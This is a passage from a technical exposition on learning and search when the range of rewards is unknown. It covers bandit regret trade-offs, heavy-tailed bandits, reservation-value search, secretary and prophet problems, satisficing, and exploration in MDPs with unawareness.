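A distribution-free guarantee gives a single function Φ such that, on every problem, expected regret after T pulls is at most (M − m) × Φ(T). The bound includes the factor M − m because regret grows with the size of the rewards. A distribution-dependent rate describes how fast regret grows on one fixed problem as T increases.

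If an agent knows the range of possible rewards, its worst-case regret over T pulls can grow like √T while its regret on each fixed problem grows like ln T. For a million pulls, √T is 1,000 and ln T is about 14.

An agent that doesn't know the range can't have both. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that if Φ(T) grows more slowly than T, then regret on any fixed problem must eventually reach at least

(1/16) × (sum of the gaps between each arm's mean and the best) × T/Φ(T)

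If Φ(T) grows like √T, so does T/Φ(T), which rules out growth like ln T. The agent can do better on fixed problems only with a weaker worst-case guarantee.

The two levers show roughly why. Suppose an agent has a guarantee with Φ(T) = √T and will make a million pulls. Suppose also that the right lever gives 25.4 with probability 0.008 and otherwise 0.4, for an average of 0.6. If the agent never sees the 25.4 and stays with the left lever, it loses about 100,000. The guarantee allows an expected loss of 25.4 × 1,000 = 25,400, so the agent can miss the large reward only about a quarter of the time. To keep the chance of missing it that low, the agent must pull the right lever at least 171 times.

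Now suppose there is no prize and the right lever always pays 0.4. Until a prize appears, the agent sees the same payments in both cases, so it must make the same 171 pulls here, all of them wasted. By the same argument, with 100 million pulls and a possible prize of 250.4, the agent must waste about 1,730 pulls. The number of wasted pulls grows about tenfold, as √T does, while ln T grows by only a third.

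Giving up the worst-case guarantee doesn't quite restore ln T regret either. Hadiji and Stoltz prove that if a strategy's regret on every fixed problem eventually grows more slowly than every power of T, that regret must still grow faster than ln T wherever there is a worse arm. A UCB rule with a slightly larger bonus can get arbitrarily close to ln T, but they note that this works only in the long run and gives up guarantees for any finite number of pulls.

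They also constructed a strategy, AHB, that attains the trade-off up to constants and logarithms of the number of arms. It pulls each arm once and uses the average of those rewards as a reference point. It then chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher estimated total rewards, and sets the strength of this preference from the data without needing to know the range. With a small probability that shrinks over time, it ignores the estimates and picks an arm uniformly at random.

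A parameter α between 1/2 and 1 controls how quickly this forced exploration fades. Worst-case regret grows like T^α, and regret on a fixed problem grows like T^(1−α). With two levers and α = 1/2, forced exploration makes the agent pull the right lever about 1,860 times in the first million pulls, and the agent would miss the 200.4 prize about 16% of the time. With α = 3/4, it makes the agent pull that lever about 80 times, and the agent would miss the prize 92% of the time. If there is no prize, the agent with α = 3/4 wastes far fewer pulls.

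The theorem concerns agents that want protection against every possible prize. It doesn't imply that an agent ignorant of the range will do badly on a typical problem. In Hadiji and Stoltz's experiments, AHB with α = 1/2 beat even the UCB rule that assumed the correct scale. An agent with good reason to think enormous prizes unlikely can explore less, but it then relies on a belief about the limit.

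### Why the top of the range matters more than the bottom

Knowing the lowest possible reward doesn't help. The hidden prizes described above lie at the top of the range, so the theorem still holds for an agent that knows that no reward is below 0. But an agent that knows only the highest possible reward can achieve regret that grows like ln T. Hadiji and Stoltz credit this result to Junya Honda and Akimichi Takemura, whose method allows rewards with no lower limit.

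Overlooking a possible prize can do more lasting harm than overlooking a possible loss, because an agent avoids a lever that looks worse than it is and doesn't get the evidence that would correct the mistake. If a hidden loss makes a lever look better than it is, the agent keeps pulling it and eventually finds out. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.6 except for one pull in 1,000, when the agent loses 200, so that its average is about 0.4. An agent that prefers it to a lever averaging 0.5 loses about 0.1 a pull, but it meets the loss after 1,000 pulls on average and can then switch. An agent that has given up on the 200.4 prize can go on losing 0.1 a pull forever.

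Hidden losses can still cause large regret. In *Visible Tails*, Do and Nguyen (2026) construct an arm that usually pays more than the best arm but has a lower mean because of rare, unbounded losses. Regret can still grow like ln T, but its coefficient is of order e^(0.27/Δ)/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the means. The exponential factor is about 800,000 for a gap of 0.02 and about 600 billion for a gap of 0.01. They prove that no strategy with logarithmic regret on all problems of this type can avoid a coefficient of this order. An agent that knows the highest possible reward is therefore sure to learn which arm is better, with regret that grows logarithmically, but perhaps not within any useful time.

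### Assumptions that restore fast learning

A known upper limit is the most direct remedy, but some other assumptions also rule out hidden prizes.

One is a limit on kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from rare, extreme values. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, so it doesn't change if all rewards double. The lever with the 200.4 prize has a kurtosis of about 1,000. Suppose the agent knew that no lever's kurtosis exceeded 10. A lever that pays either 0.4 or a rarer prize would then have to pay the prize at least once every 12 pulls or so on average, and the chance of 53 pulls without a prize would be at most about 1%. According to Hadiji and Stoltz, Tor Lattimore showed in 2017 that a known limit on kurtosis makes logarithmic regret possible. They add that rewards within a finite range can have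 arbitrarily high kurtosis, so an agent can't assume a limit on kurtosis just because it knows its rewards are limited.

The agent may instead know the family of distributions its rewards come from. If a lever's payments are spread evenly over some unknown interval, the highest of n payments falls short of the top by an average of only 1/(n + 1) of the interval's length. Hadiji and Stoltz cite an algorithm for this case with regret that grows like ln T, so not knowing the range multiplies regret by at most a constant factor.

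Auer and colleagues proposed a similar rule for rewards that follow normal distributions with unknown means and variances. Its regret also grows logarithmically, although their proof relies on two bounds that they could check only numerically. Normally distributed rewards have no upper limit, so an agent can sometimes learn fast without one. It can do so because it can estimate from ordinary rewards how likely extreme ones are. For example, an agent that has seen the typical spread of a normal distribution can work out that a reward ten times that spread above the mean will practically never occur.

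Each of these assumptions has to come from something other than the observed rewards. For example, ten rewards of 0.4 could come from a distribution with a low kurtosis or from one with a kurtosis of a million.

### Rewards with no limit at all

In investing and online advertising, rare, extreme results can account for much of the total. Researchers model such cases with heavy-tailed bandits. In these models, the reward X has no upper limit, but the average of |X|^(1+ε) is at most some number u, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε is 1, this limits the average squared reward. Smaller values of ε allow more extreme rewards.

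An agent that knows ε and u can achieve worst-case regret that grows like T^(1/(1+ε)), which is √T when ε is 1. In a 2025 open problem, Gianmarco Genalti and Alberto Maria Metelli asked how well an agent can do without these numbers, and whether there is a best assumption that would make up for not having them.

Genalti and Metelli (2026) answered the first question themselves in *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, which proves a trade-off like Hadiji and Stoltz's for an agent that doesn't know u. When ε is 1, the rate on a fixed problem times the square of the worst-case rate must be at least of order T². If the two rates are equal, both grow like T^(2/3), and no agent that doesn't know u can have a better worst-case rate. Over a million pulls, T^(2/3) is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

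The agent has to search for prizes more thoroughly than with a limited range because the guarantee allows less regret when a prize is large. Hadiji and Stoltz's guarantee grows with the prize itself, so it allows a regret of about 200 × Φ(T) for the lever with the 200.4 prize. Genalti and Metelli's guarantee grows with the square root of the average squared reward, which is only about 6.3 for the same lever because the prize is so rare.

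The algorithm reaches these rates, up to logarithmic factors, by pulling the arms in turn for a fixed number of rounds, estimating each arm's mean, and then pulling only the arm with the highest estimate. It estimates each mean by dividing the arm's rewards into blocks, averaging each block, and taking the median of the averages, so that single extreme rewards don't distort the estimate.

In the two-lever example, this protection leads the algorithm to choose the worse lever. With a million pulls planned, it tries each lever about 6,600 times, in 338 blocks of 19. It will probably see the 200.4 prize six or seven times, but nearly all the blocks contain no prize, so its estimate for the right lever is still 0.4. It then stays with the left lever and forgoes about 100,000 in reward. An ordinary average would probably have favoured the right lever. The guarantee still holds, because it leaves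 out logarithmic factors, and with a long enough run the blocks would become large enough to contain prizes. But the estimator is designed to discount rare rewards, so it may be a poor choice for an agent that expects its best rewards to be rare.

An agent that also doesn't know ε can use a version set for ε = 1. Its regret grows more slowly than T for every fixed ε, but Genalti and Metelli prove that no strategy can guarantee this for all values of ε at once.

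Do and Nguyen address the second question. Their condition, called visibility, concerns the best arm only. Take any set of its rewards with a total probability p no greater than some limit q. Let b be the amount that these rewards add to the arm's mean, calculated as p times the difference between their average and the overall mean. Let v be (1 − p) times the variance of the arm's other rewards. The arm is visible if, for some constant a,

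b ≤ a√(pv)

for every such set. After about 1/p pulls, the agent may well have seen none of the rewards in the set, and the standard error of its estimate is about √(pv). Visibility means that whatever is still hidden amounts to at most a standard errors, so an agent that knows a can add a large enough bonus to cover it.

The lever that pays 0.4 or a prize is not visible for any a, because its payments apart from the prize never vary, so v is 0 while b is about 0.2. If its ordinary payments were 0 or 1 with an average of 0.4, a would have to be at least 13 for the lever to be visible when the prize has a chance of one in 1,000, and at least 408 when the chance is one in a million.

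Do and Nguyen give an algorithm with logarithmic regret when the best arm is visible and the agent knows a and q, even if the rewards have infinite variance. They also prove a converse for strategies that limit their exploration in the way that fast learning requires. For any such strategy and any arm that violates the corresponding condition, there is a problem with that arm on which the strategy's regret grows like a power of T.

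Many arms with unlimited rewards are visible. If an arm's rewards are symmetric about the mean, large gains are as common as equally large losses, so an agent can learn the spread from the losses even when it hasn't seen the gains. Many Pareto distributions, a standard model for wealth and other very unequal quantities, also qualify. They produce large rewards of every size, so an agent usually sees some moderately large ones before the huge ones.

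This seems a good answer, but the agent still needs to know a and q. Do and Nguyen prove that if a and q are unknown, no strategy has logarithmic regret on every problem with a visible best arm, though a strategy can come arbitrarily close. An agent may find it easier to judge whether ordinary rewards give warning of extreme ones than to name the highest possible reward, but it can't settle either question from past rewards alone.

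### Rescaling the rewards already seen

Learning programs often face rewards on very different scales. One game may award single points and another thousands, and a program set up for the first may learn badly from the second. The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. This keeps learning stable but discards the size of a prize. The lever that sometimes pays 200.4 then appears to average 0.4006, so an agent would prefer the left lever even after finding the prize.

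Adaptive rescaling keeps more information. The program subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running measure of spread. Some newer methods instead use the average and spread of a batch of attempts at the same task. If every attempt in the batch gives 0.4, they all become zero, and the program learns nothing about which attempt was better or what other rewards might be possible.

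Hadiji and Stoltz tested a UCB rule that estimates the reward range as the difference between the highest and lowest rewards seen so far, and rescales accordingly. When rewards varied widely, it did about as well as the rule that assumed the correct scale. But the best arm in those tests gave the highest possible reward more than one time in ten, so the agent soon observed it. Hadiji and Stoltz could not prove a guarantee for this rule that matched their lower bounds.

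On the two levers, a learner using the same rule would get payments of 0 and 1 from the left lever and set its range to 1. It would then explore exactly as if the plate were there. Over a million pulls it would try the right lever about 2,500 times, enough to find the 200.4 prize about nine times in ten. If the prize were 20,000.4 and came up with a chance of one in 100,000 per pull, the learner would miss it more than 97% of the time.

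An agent that rescales its rewards behaves the same when every reward is multiplied by 100, so the units don't matter. But an unseen reward can be any size relative to the rewards already seen, and changing the units doesn't change that ratio.

*Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal, 2026) proposes a more sophisticated method with the same limitation. To score a lever, the agent assigns weights to the rewards it has seen from that lever, choosing the weights that give the highest average while staying not too far from equal. This needs no assumption about the scale of the rewards, but the score can never exceed the largest reward seen. If the right lever has only ever given a reward of 0.4, its score is exactly 0.4, however many times it has been pulled.

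They therefore add forced exploration, so whenever some arm has had fewer than g(t) pulls by time t, the agent pulls the arm it has tried least. If g grows faster than ln t and the rewards are not heavy-tailed, expected regret is at most g(T) times the sum of the gaps, plus a constant that depends on the problem. The constant can be very large. With g(t) = (ln t)², the agent has to pull the right lever only 191 times in the first million pulls, and those 191 pulls would miss the 200.4 prize about 83% of the time. The rule doesn't require a thousandth pull of that lever until about 50 trillion pulls in total, and the constant has to be large enough to cover what the agent loses before then.

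## Deciding when to stop looking

An agent pulling levers can go back to one it has neglected, but someone looking for a flat or a job usually ends the search by accepting one offer and keeping it. So they have to decide when an offer is good enough, which depends on what else might turn up and how good offers can get.

### Search when the range is known

In the standard economic model, an agent pays a fixed cost c to see one offer drawn at random from a known distribution. It can then accept the offer or pay c to see another. As McMillan and Rothschild (1994) explain in *Search*, the best strategy is to set a reservation value z and accept the first offer that reaches it. If the agent doesn't discount the future, z is the value at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost:

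c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

Here X is the next offer. Offers below z count as zero gain because an agent already holding z would ignore them.

Suppose offers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each costs 0.02 to see. If the agent holds an offer worth z, the next offer is better with probability 1 − z, and when it is better, it is better by (1 − z)/2 on average. The expected gain from looking once more is therefore (1 − z)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.02 when z is 0.8. The agent should therefore accept the first offer above 0.8. One offer in five meets this threshold, so the agent pays 0.10 on average to find an offer worth 0.9 on average, for a net value of 0.8. The net value equals the threshold because an agent holding an offer worth 0.8 is indifferent between keeping it and starting again.

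Only offers above z enter the formula, so the top of the range is what matters. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended the rule to options with different known distributions. The agent gives each option a reservation value, tries the highest first, and stops when its best find so far exceeds every remaining reservation value. Suppose one box holds a prize drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and another holds 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 0.5 on average and cost 0.02 to open. The first has a reservation value of 0.8 and the second 9.6, so the agent should open the second box first. If the rare prize were only 1, the second box's reservation value would be 0.6 and the order would reverse.

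An agent that is wrong about the range of offers sets the wrong standard for accepting one. For offers spread evenly between 0 and M, the right standard, or reservation value, is M − √(2cM). If offers run up to 2, this is about 1.72. An agent that keeps its standard at 0.8 accepts three offers in five and ends up with about 1.37 after search costs, a loss of 0.35. If offers stop at 0.5, the right standard is about 0.36, and an agent holding out for 0.8 never accepts anything. After 18 draws, its search costs equal what a well-informed agent would have gained, and they keep growing because it is still searching. Guessing too high is therefore the worse error here, whereas with levers guessing too low did the lasting harm.

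In both cases the agent has evidence of its mistake. When offers go up to 2, five out of six offers it accepts are above 1, which it had thought impossible. When they stop at 0.5, it sees ten offers in a row of at most 0.5, which would happen only about once in 1,000 searches if offers went up to 1. A sensible agent would change its beliefs as it searched, and would then have to change its standard for accepting an offer.

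Some distributions have no right standard for when to stop. If extreme offers are common enough to make the average infinite, the expected gain from one more draw is infinite whatever offer the agent already holds. McMillan and Rothschild note that whether a best rule exists depends on the distribution having finite moments.

### When a better offer is a reason to go on

Rothschild (1974), in *Searching for the Lowest Price When the Distribution of Prices Is Unknown*, called it absurd to suppose that shoppers know how prices are distributed. In his model, the buyer knows which prices are possible but not how common each one is. The buyer starts with probabilities for the possible distributions and updates them after every quote, so each quote is both an offer and evidence about what other shops charge.

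A buyer who learns about prices while searching should sometimes accept a high price but refuse a lower one. *Expected Utility-Maximizing Price Search with Learning* (Harstad and Postlewaite, 1979) gives an example from Rothschild in which prices can be 1, 2 or 3 and each quote costs 0.01. The buyer believes that either every shop charges 3, or 99% of shops charge 1 and the rest charge 2. If the first quote is 3, the buyer can infer that every shop charges 3, and should buy. If the first quote is 2, nearly every other shop must charge 1, so the buyer should get another quote and can expect to spend about 1.01 from then on.

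The same thing can happen when an agent doesn't know the range of its rewards. In *Non-Bayesian Optimal Search and Dynamic Implementation*, Gershkov and Moldovanu (2010) consider a seller with one object and two buyers who arrive in turn. Buyers' values are spread evenly either between 0 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 1, and the seller thinks the two ranges equally likely. The seller wants the object to go to someone who values it highly. If the first buyer's value is 0.45, the seller should hand over the object, because the next buyer's value will average 0.25. If it is 0.6, the seller should wait, because the next will average 0.75. The seller should accept values from 0.25 to 0.5 and above 0.75, but refuse those between 0.5 and 0.75.

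Under this policy, the person who gets the object values it at 0.5625 on average. Gershkov and Moldovanu also tried two simpler ways of learning from the first buyer, and both led to a single cut-off at 0.5. This cut-off yields only 0.5 on average, the same as giving the object to the first buyer without asking. The seller always refuses the first buyer when values are low and always accepts when they are high, so the cut-off never helps the seller pick the better of two buyers in the same range.

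Real markets may work this way too. Drivers often don't know the wholesale price of fuel, so a high price at one petrol station may mean that costs are high everywhere, while a moderate one may mean that costs are low and this station is overcharging. *Non-Reservation Price Equilibria and Consumer Search* (Janssen, Parakhonyak and Parakhonyak, 2014) models such a market. In some versions of the model, buyers accept a higher first price but reject a lower one. Buyers also compare more prices when they are unsure about costs, which can force firms to charge less. Janssen and colleagues note that online book buyers sometimes go back to an earlier shop before trying all the others, which learning can explain but a fixed reservation price can't.

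Rothschild showed that a buyer still uses an ordinary cut-off if its initial beliefs follow a Dirichlet distribution. With such beliefs, seeing one price leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Laplace's rule of succession comes from a belief of this kind. The buyer in the example has very different beliefs, because a quote of 2 rules out a price of 3, which the buyer had thought possible.

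Even an ordinary cut-off changes as the agent learns. Suppose offers can be worth 1, 2 or 3, each costs 0.18 to see, and the agent uses Laplace's rule and can return to earlier offers. Its first offer is a 2. The chance that the next is a 3 is 1/4, so the expected gain is 0.25 and the agent should look again. After three draws in total without a 3, the chance has fallen to 1/6 and the expected gain is less than the cost, so the agent goes back to the 2. Rothschild called such searchers discouraged. He proved that a buyer in his model will accept any price after some finite number of searches, so the buyer can't search forever like the agent holding out for 0.8.

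This protection holds only if the buyer's list of possible prices is complete. An agent that has listed 1, 2 and 3 and then sees an offer of 50 has to revise the list as well as the probabilities, and Rothschild's result doesn't cover that. Buyers also have an advantage over most other searchers, since prices don't normally go below zero. A buyer with a quote of 3 can't gain more than 3 by looking further, however little it knows about the shops, while an agent looking for high rewards has no such limit on what it could gain.

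### Rules that use only ranks

An agent that only compares offers with one another doesn't need to make assumptions about their size. In the secretary problem, a known number of offers arrive in random order, and an agent that wants the best one must accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. The solution is to refuse about the first 37% (a share of 1/e, where e is about 2.718) and then take the first offer that is better than all the earlier ones. Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2018) note in *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* that this rule finds the best offer with probability 1/e, and that no rule can guarantee a higher chance.

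The agent makes the same choices whether the offers' values range up to 1 or up to a million. But the rule maximises only the chance of getting the best offer, and treats the second best as no better than the worst. Suppose there are 100 offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent has to take the last one if it has refused the rest. If it skips the first 37, it gets the best offer 37% of the time, and the offer it takes is worth 0.80 on average. About as often, the best offer is among those it skipped, so it ends up with the last one, worth about 0.5 on average. If it skips only the first nine, it gets the best offer just 22% of the time, but the average value of the offer it takes rises to about 0.905.

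The rule also ignores the cost of searching. At 0.02 an offer, looking at 37 offers costs 0.74 before the agent can accept anything.

An agent that sees the actual values and knows their distribution can raise its chance of getting the best offer to about 58%. If it knows only the type of distribution, it may still be unable to guarantee a chance better than 1/e. Correa and colleagues report that this is the limit when offers are spread evenly over an interval whose ends are random and unknown. The same knowledge was enough for fast learning with levers because an agent can pull a lever again after learning what it is worth, whereas it can't take back an offer it has refused.

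*On the game of googol* (1992) credits the statistician Thomas Ferguson with the more general result that, in the worst case, seeing the numbers gives an agent no advantage over seeing only their ranks. *A Solution to the Game of Googol* (Gnedin, 1994) constructs, for every number of offers above two, a way of generating the offers such that an agent who knows it exactly can still do no better than by using only their ranks.

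### How much of the best offer an agent can secure

Most agents care how good their offer is, not just whether it was the best. Correa and colleagues compare the expected value of the offer an agent takes with the expected value of the best of all n offers. They assume that the offers are independent draws from one distribution and that the agent can keep looking without penalty but can't return to an offer it has passed up. An agent that knows the distribution can always secure about 74.5% of the expected best offer. If it doesn't know the distribution, it can still secure at least 1/e, or about 37%, by using the secretary rule, which finds the best offer at least that often.

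The second figure counts every offer except the best as worth nothing, so the same rule can secure more. With 100 evenly spread offers, it secures about 81%. But Correa and colleagues prove that when there are many offers, no rule can guarantee more than 1/e by any fixed margin.

The argument is easiest to see with two offers. The agent's rule then assigns a probability of accepting the first offer to each size it might have. Any infinite list of probabilities contains an infinite sublist whose members are nearly equal. If offers come only in the sizes corresponding to that sublist, the agent is about equally likely to accept the first one whatever its size. A theorem by Frank Ramsey extends this to longer searches, where the agent responds only to whether an offer is the best so far.

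For n offers, Correa and colleagues choose sizes from such a list so that one is at least n³ times as large as any other, and give that size a probability of 1/n² per offer. With ten offers, it appears in about 10% of searches but accounts for about 99% of the expected best offer, much like the hidden prize on the right lever. The agent's share is therefore almost equal to its chance of picking the single best offer, so the task becomes the secretary problem again.

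*Unknown I.I.D. Prophets* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent who has a finite list of possible distributions and knows the probability of each. A merchant, for example, might know how much customers will pay on good days and on bad days, but not which kind of day it is. Even then, no guarantee above 1/e covers every such list, which answers the objection that the previous distribution is designed to defeat one particular rule. This agent has only known unknowns, so having thought of every possibility doesn't by itself improve the guarantee. The paper leaves open whether an agent with a short list can do better.

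Earlier draws from the same distribution help. In the 2018 method, an agent that has already seen n − 1 sample draws accepts the first offer if it beats all of them. Otherwise it adds the refused offer to its samples, discards one at random, and repeats the comparison with the next offer. The agent has a 1/n chance of accepting each offer it reaches, and an accepted offer is worth as much on average as the best of n. Since it accepts something at least 63.2% of the time, its average reward is at least 63.2% of the average value of the best of n.

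Later work improved on this. Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-only Prophet Inequalities*, collect the results and add one for an agent that knows only the number of offers and the expected value of the best one:

| What the agent knows besides n | Share it can guarantee | Limit for any rule when n is large |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| n/2 earlier draws | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| n earlier draws | 0.671 | 0.693 |
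| The expected value of the best offer | 0.7419 | slightly below 0.7454 |
| The whole distribution | 0.7454 | 0.7454 |

A single number, the expected value of the best offer, can nearly replace the whole distribution. Feng and colleagues' agent starts with a high standard and lowers it over time, slowly at first and then faster. In a simpler version, the agent starts by demanding the full expected value of the best offer and lowers its standard steadily to zero, which guarantees a share of 0.6906. This works even with a rare, enormous offer. In the ten-offer example, the expected best offer is about 96 times the largest ordinary one, so the agent refuses ordinary offers until almost the end and takes the enormous one if it comes.

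An agent in an unexplored environment doesn't have this number and can't learn it from a few observations. Correa and colleagues show that the guarantee stays at 1/e unless the number of past offers grows in proportion to the number still to come. Ten past offers help somewhat if the agent will see twenty more, but in the worst case they barely help if it will see a million.

### Aspiration levels

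The economist Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "satisficing" in the 1950s, doubted that people calculate the best possible choice. He thought they have an aspiration level, an idea of what is good enough, and take the first option that meets it. The level rises when good options come easily and falls when they are hard to find. It works like a reservation value but comes from experience, so the agent doesn't need to know the distribution of rewards.

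*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits* (2024) applies this idea to bandit problems, using a measure that counts only how far each chosen arm's average reward falls below a level S. Suppose S is 0.45, the left lever averages 0.5 and the right one always gives 0.4. Each pull of the right lever then adds a loss of 0.05, and pulls of the left lever add none. An agent using UCB1 keeps returning to the right lever, so its total loss grows without limit.

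A method designed for this measure can keep the total loss below a constant if some arm is better than S. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends the approach to agents with limited budgets. In each round, the agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm to find a candidate arm. It tries that arm a fixed number of times, then stays with it until a statistical test ends the round.

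The agent no longer has to search for the highest reward, but only because the measure doesn't count anything above S. An agent that stays with the left lever has no loss by this measure, even if an undiscovered prize raises the right lever's average to 0.88.

The choice of S therefore matters a lot. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) defines the optimal level as one that only the best arm meets, so an agent looking for a good enough arm finds the best one. For the two levers, this level is between 0.4 and 0.5 if there is no prize and between 0.5 and 0.88 if there is. An agent with a level of 0.45 may settle for the left lever whether or not there is a prize. An agent with a level of 0.7 has reason to keep looking for the prize, but if there is no prize, neither lever will meet its level. When no arm meets the level, the loss grows in proportion to the number of pulls,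 whatever method the agent uses.

Letting the level adjust, as Simon suggested, prevents an endless search but can make the agent settle for too little. Suppose a machine has many levers, each of which pays a fixed amount. One in ten pays 0.9 and the rest pay 0.4. The agent starts with a level of 0.8 and lowers it by 0.1 after each lever that falls short. After four disappointments the level is 0.4, so the agent accepts the fifth lever whatever it pays. The chance that all five pay 0.4 is 59%. In that case, the agent stays with a lever that pays less than half of what it could get. Since that lever always pays what the agent expects, nothing prompts it to raise its level.

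If the agent lowers its level by only 0.01 each time, it tries up to 41 levers and misses the better kind just 1.3% of the time. But on a machine where every lever gives a reward of 0.4, it tries 41 levers without finding a better one. And if only one lever in a hundred gives 0.9, it still misses the better kind 66% of the time. The right speed depends on how rare good levers are, which the agent doesn't know. It can occasionally try a new lever even when it is satisfied, but this is forced exploration again, with the same drawbacks as before.

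### How people learn to stop

In experiments, people often stop searching too early. Studies of the classic secretary problem had found no evidence that people learn to do better, but in that problem they can't learn about the size of offers. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2017) therefore ran a large experiment in which people searched repeatedly from the same distribution and could learn what a good offer looked like. Participants improved substantially and ended up stopping at nearly the best times.

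Goldstein and colleagues compared several models of how the participants decided when to stop. The best were threshold models, in which a person stops when an offer is high enough for that stage of the search. This suggests that people carried knowledge about the size of offers from one search to the next instead of relying only on ranks. Knowing the distribution gives an agent a better chance of finding the top offer.

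People improved through repetition, which an agent on its first search hasn't had. What they learned about one distribution could also mislead them about another. Someone used to offers between 0 and 1 might reject everything below 0.8 in a search where no offer exceeds 0.5.

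## Discovering actions and goals by exploring

Someone looking for a flat knows they can always ask to see another, even with no idea how good it will be. An agent that has never thought of the lever behind the panel doesn't know that pulling it is an available action, and it learns nothing about that lever by pulling the two visible ones, however often it does so. In *MDPs with Unawareness*, Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) worked out when such an agent can still learn to act well and how long it needs.

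### Exploring as an action

The model starts from a Markov decision process in which the agent may be unaware of some states and actions. Unknown states cause little trouble, because the agent can learn about them as usual once a known action leads to them. Unknown actions are harder, since the agent can't perform an action it doesn't know about. The model therefore adds an explore action to every state. Exploring leaves the agent in the same state but sometimes makes it aware of a new action, so the agent has a reason to explore only if it suspects that there are actions it doesn't know about. Exploring can represent pressing random keys in a video game without reading the instructions, or thinking about a chess position.

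A function D(j, t) describes how hard it is to find new actions. It gives the probability that the t-th attempt in a state finds one, if j actions are still missing there and the first t − 1 attempts found nothing. The agent doesn't know j, but it can consider its chance of success for different values of j. Halpern and colleagues assume that D never decreases as the number of missing actions increases.

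How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone has less surface left to check after each failure, so D rises. When someone looks for a proof, each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists, so D falls. If each attempt tests a random possibility from a fixed set, D stays the same.

### Searching forever without success

Suppose the best visible lever gives 0.5 and the agent knows that there is exactly one hidden lever, which always gives 10. All it lacks is the way to reach that lever. Suppose also that D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)², so that the first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9 and the third with probability 1/16. The chance that the first t attempts all fail is

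(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2)/(2(t + 1))

This is because 1 − 1/n² equals (n − 1)/n times (n + 1)/n, and nearly everything cancels when one multiplies the factors. The chance of having found nothing is 0.75 after one attempt, about 0.545 after ten and about 0.5005 after a thousand. It always stays above one half, so no strategy can average more than 5.25 a pull.

In bandit problems, knowing the upper limit was enough to restore fast learning. Here the agent knows the upper limit and that one particular lever reaches it, but it still can't learn to do well. Similarly, a mathematician can know exactly how valuable a proof would be without knowing what to write.

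If every attempt instead had a 5% chance of success, the probability of 60 failures in a row would be only about 5%, and of 90 in a row about 1%. The agent would almost certainly find the lever eventually.

The two cases differ in whether the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + ... grows without limit. The chance of failing every time is at most e raised to minus this sum, so it shrinks to zero if the sum keeps growing without limit. If the sum levels off and no single attempt is certain to succeed, some chance of failing every time always remains. The sum grows without limit when the chance is a constant 5%, but stays below 0.65 when it is 1/(t + 1)².

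Halpern and colleagues prove that if the sum grows without limit, an agent can learn to act near-optimally, meaning that with high probability its average reward eventually comes within any chosen distance of the best possible. They also prove that if the sum converges, every algorithm falls short of the best possible by at least a fixed amount in at least one environment consistent with what the agent knows.

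The second half requires that the agent has at least two states and some missing actions, and that the upper limit is higher than anything its known actions can achieve. The sum uses j = 1 because the agent can't rule out that the one state that matters is missing only one action. If there is just one state, this reasoning fails, and the sum that must converge is the one for the actual number of missing actions. But the result holds even if the agent knows every state, the total number of actions, what its known actions do and the upper limit.

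The speed at which the sum grows determines how long the agent needs:

| Chance that attempt t succeeds | Attempts needed for a 90% chance of a find | Attempts needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 45 | 90 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9 | 99 |
| roughly 1/(t ln t) | 8,103 | about 10⁴³ |
| 1/(t + 1)² | impossible | impossible |

The second row is about as slow as a practical search can be. Its sum grows like ln t, and Halpern and colleagues prove that learning takes a reasonable time, meaning one bounded by a fixed power of the quantities that describe the problem, only if the sum grows at least that fast. In the third row the agent is sure to succeed eventually, but the chance that t attempts all fail is exactly 1/(1 + ln(t + 1)), which falls too slowly for the search to be practical. Halpern and colleagues conclude that when discovery is this unlikely, a robot's designer should have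 engineers devise the actions rather than rely on the robot to find them.

They also show what can happen if D falls as j rises. Suppose a machine's hidden levers give rewards of 1, 2, 3 and so on, up to an unknown number, and D(j, t) = 1/(t + j). The chance of t failures in a row is then j/(t + j). An agent that knows there are at most 10 hidden levers has at least a 90% chance of finding one within 90 attempts. Without a limit on their number, the agent can never conclude anything from its failures, because there could always be nine times as many hidden levers as attempts, and the chance of having found none would then be 90%. The best of those levers might give ten times as much as the best it knows. In this example, the agent needs a limit on the number of actions, which is also a limit on reward.

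The example is less contrived than it may look, because environments with more to find can also be larger, with the good things further apart. A bigger building has more rooms worth finding, but a visitor who opens a few doors at random may be less likely to find one.

### URMAX

The algorithm that achieves near-optimal behaviour whenever it is possible is URMAX. It adapts R-max, which plans as if every untried action led to an imaginary state that always gives the maximum reward. URMAX plans as if exploring did so too. Once the agent has explored K₀ times in a state, the algorithm sets the reward for exploring there to minus infinity, so the agent never does it again in that round. K₀ is the smallest number of attempts for which

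D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(1, K₀) ≥ ln(4N/δ)

where N is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of failure. If any action is missing in a state, this many attempts will miss all of them with a probability of at most δ/(4N). With ten states and a δ of 0.1, K₀ is 120 if every attempt has a 5% chance and 609 if the chance is 1/(t + 1). In the third row of the table it is more than 10¹⁷⁰.

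The agent needs four numbers to run this: how many states there are, how many actions, the highest reward, and how many steps a good policy needs before its average reward settles. URMAX doesn't know any of them, so it guesses:

1. It starts with the numbers of states and actions it is aware of, and sets the other two guesses to 1.
2. It learns and plans as if the guesses were right, and breaks off if it meets more states, more actions or a higher reward than they allow.
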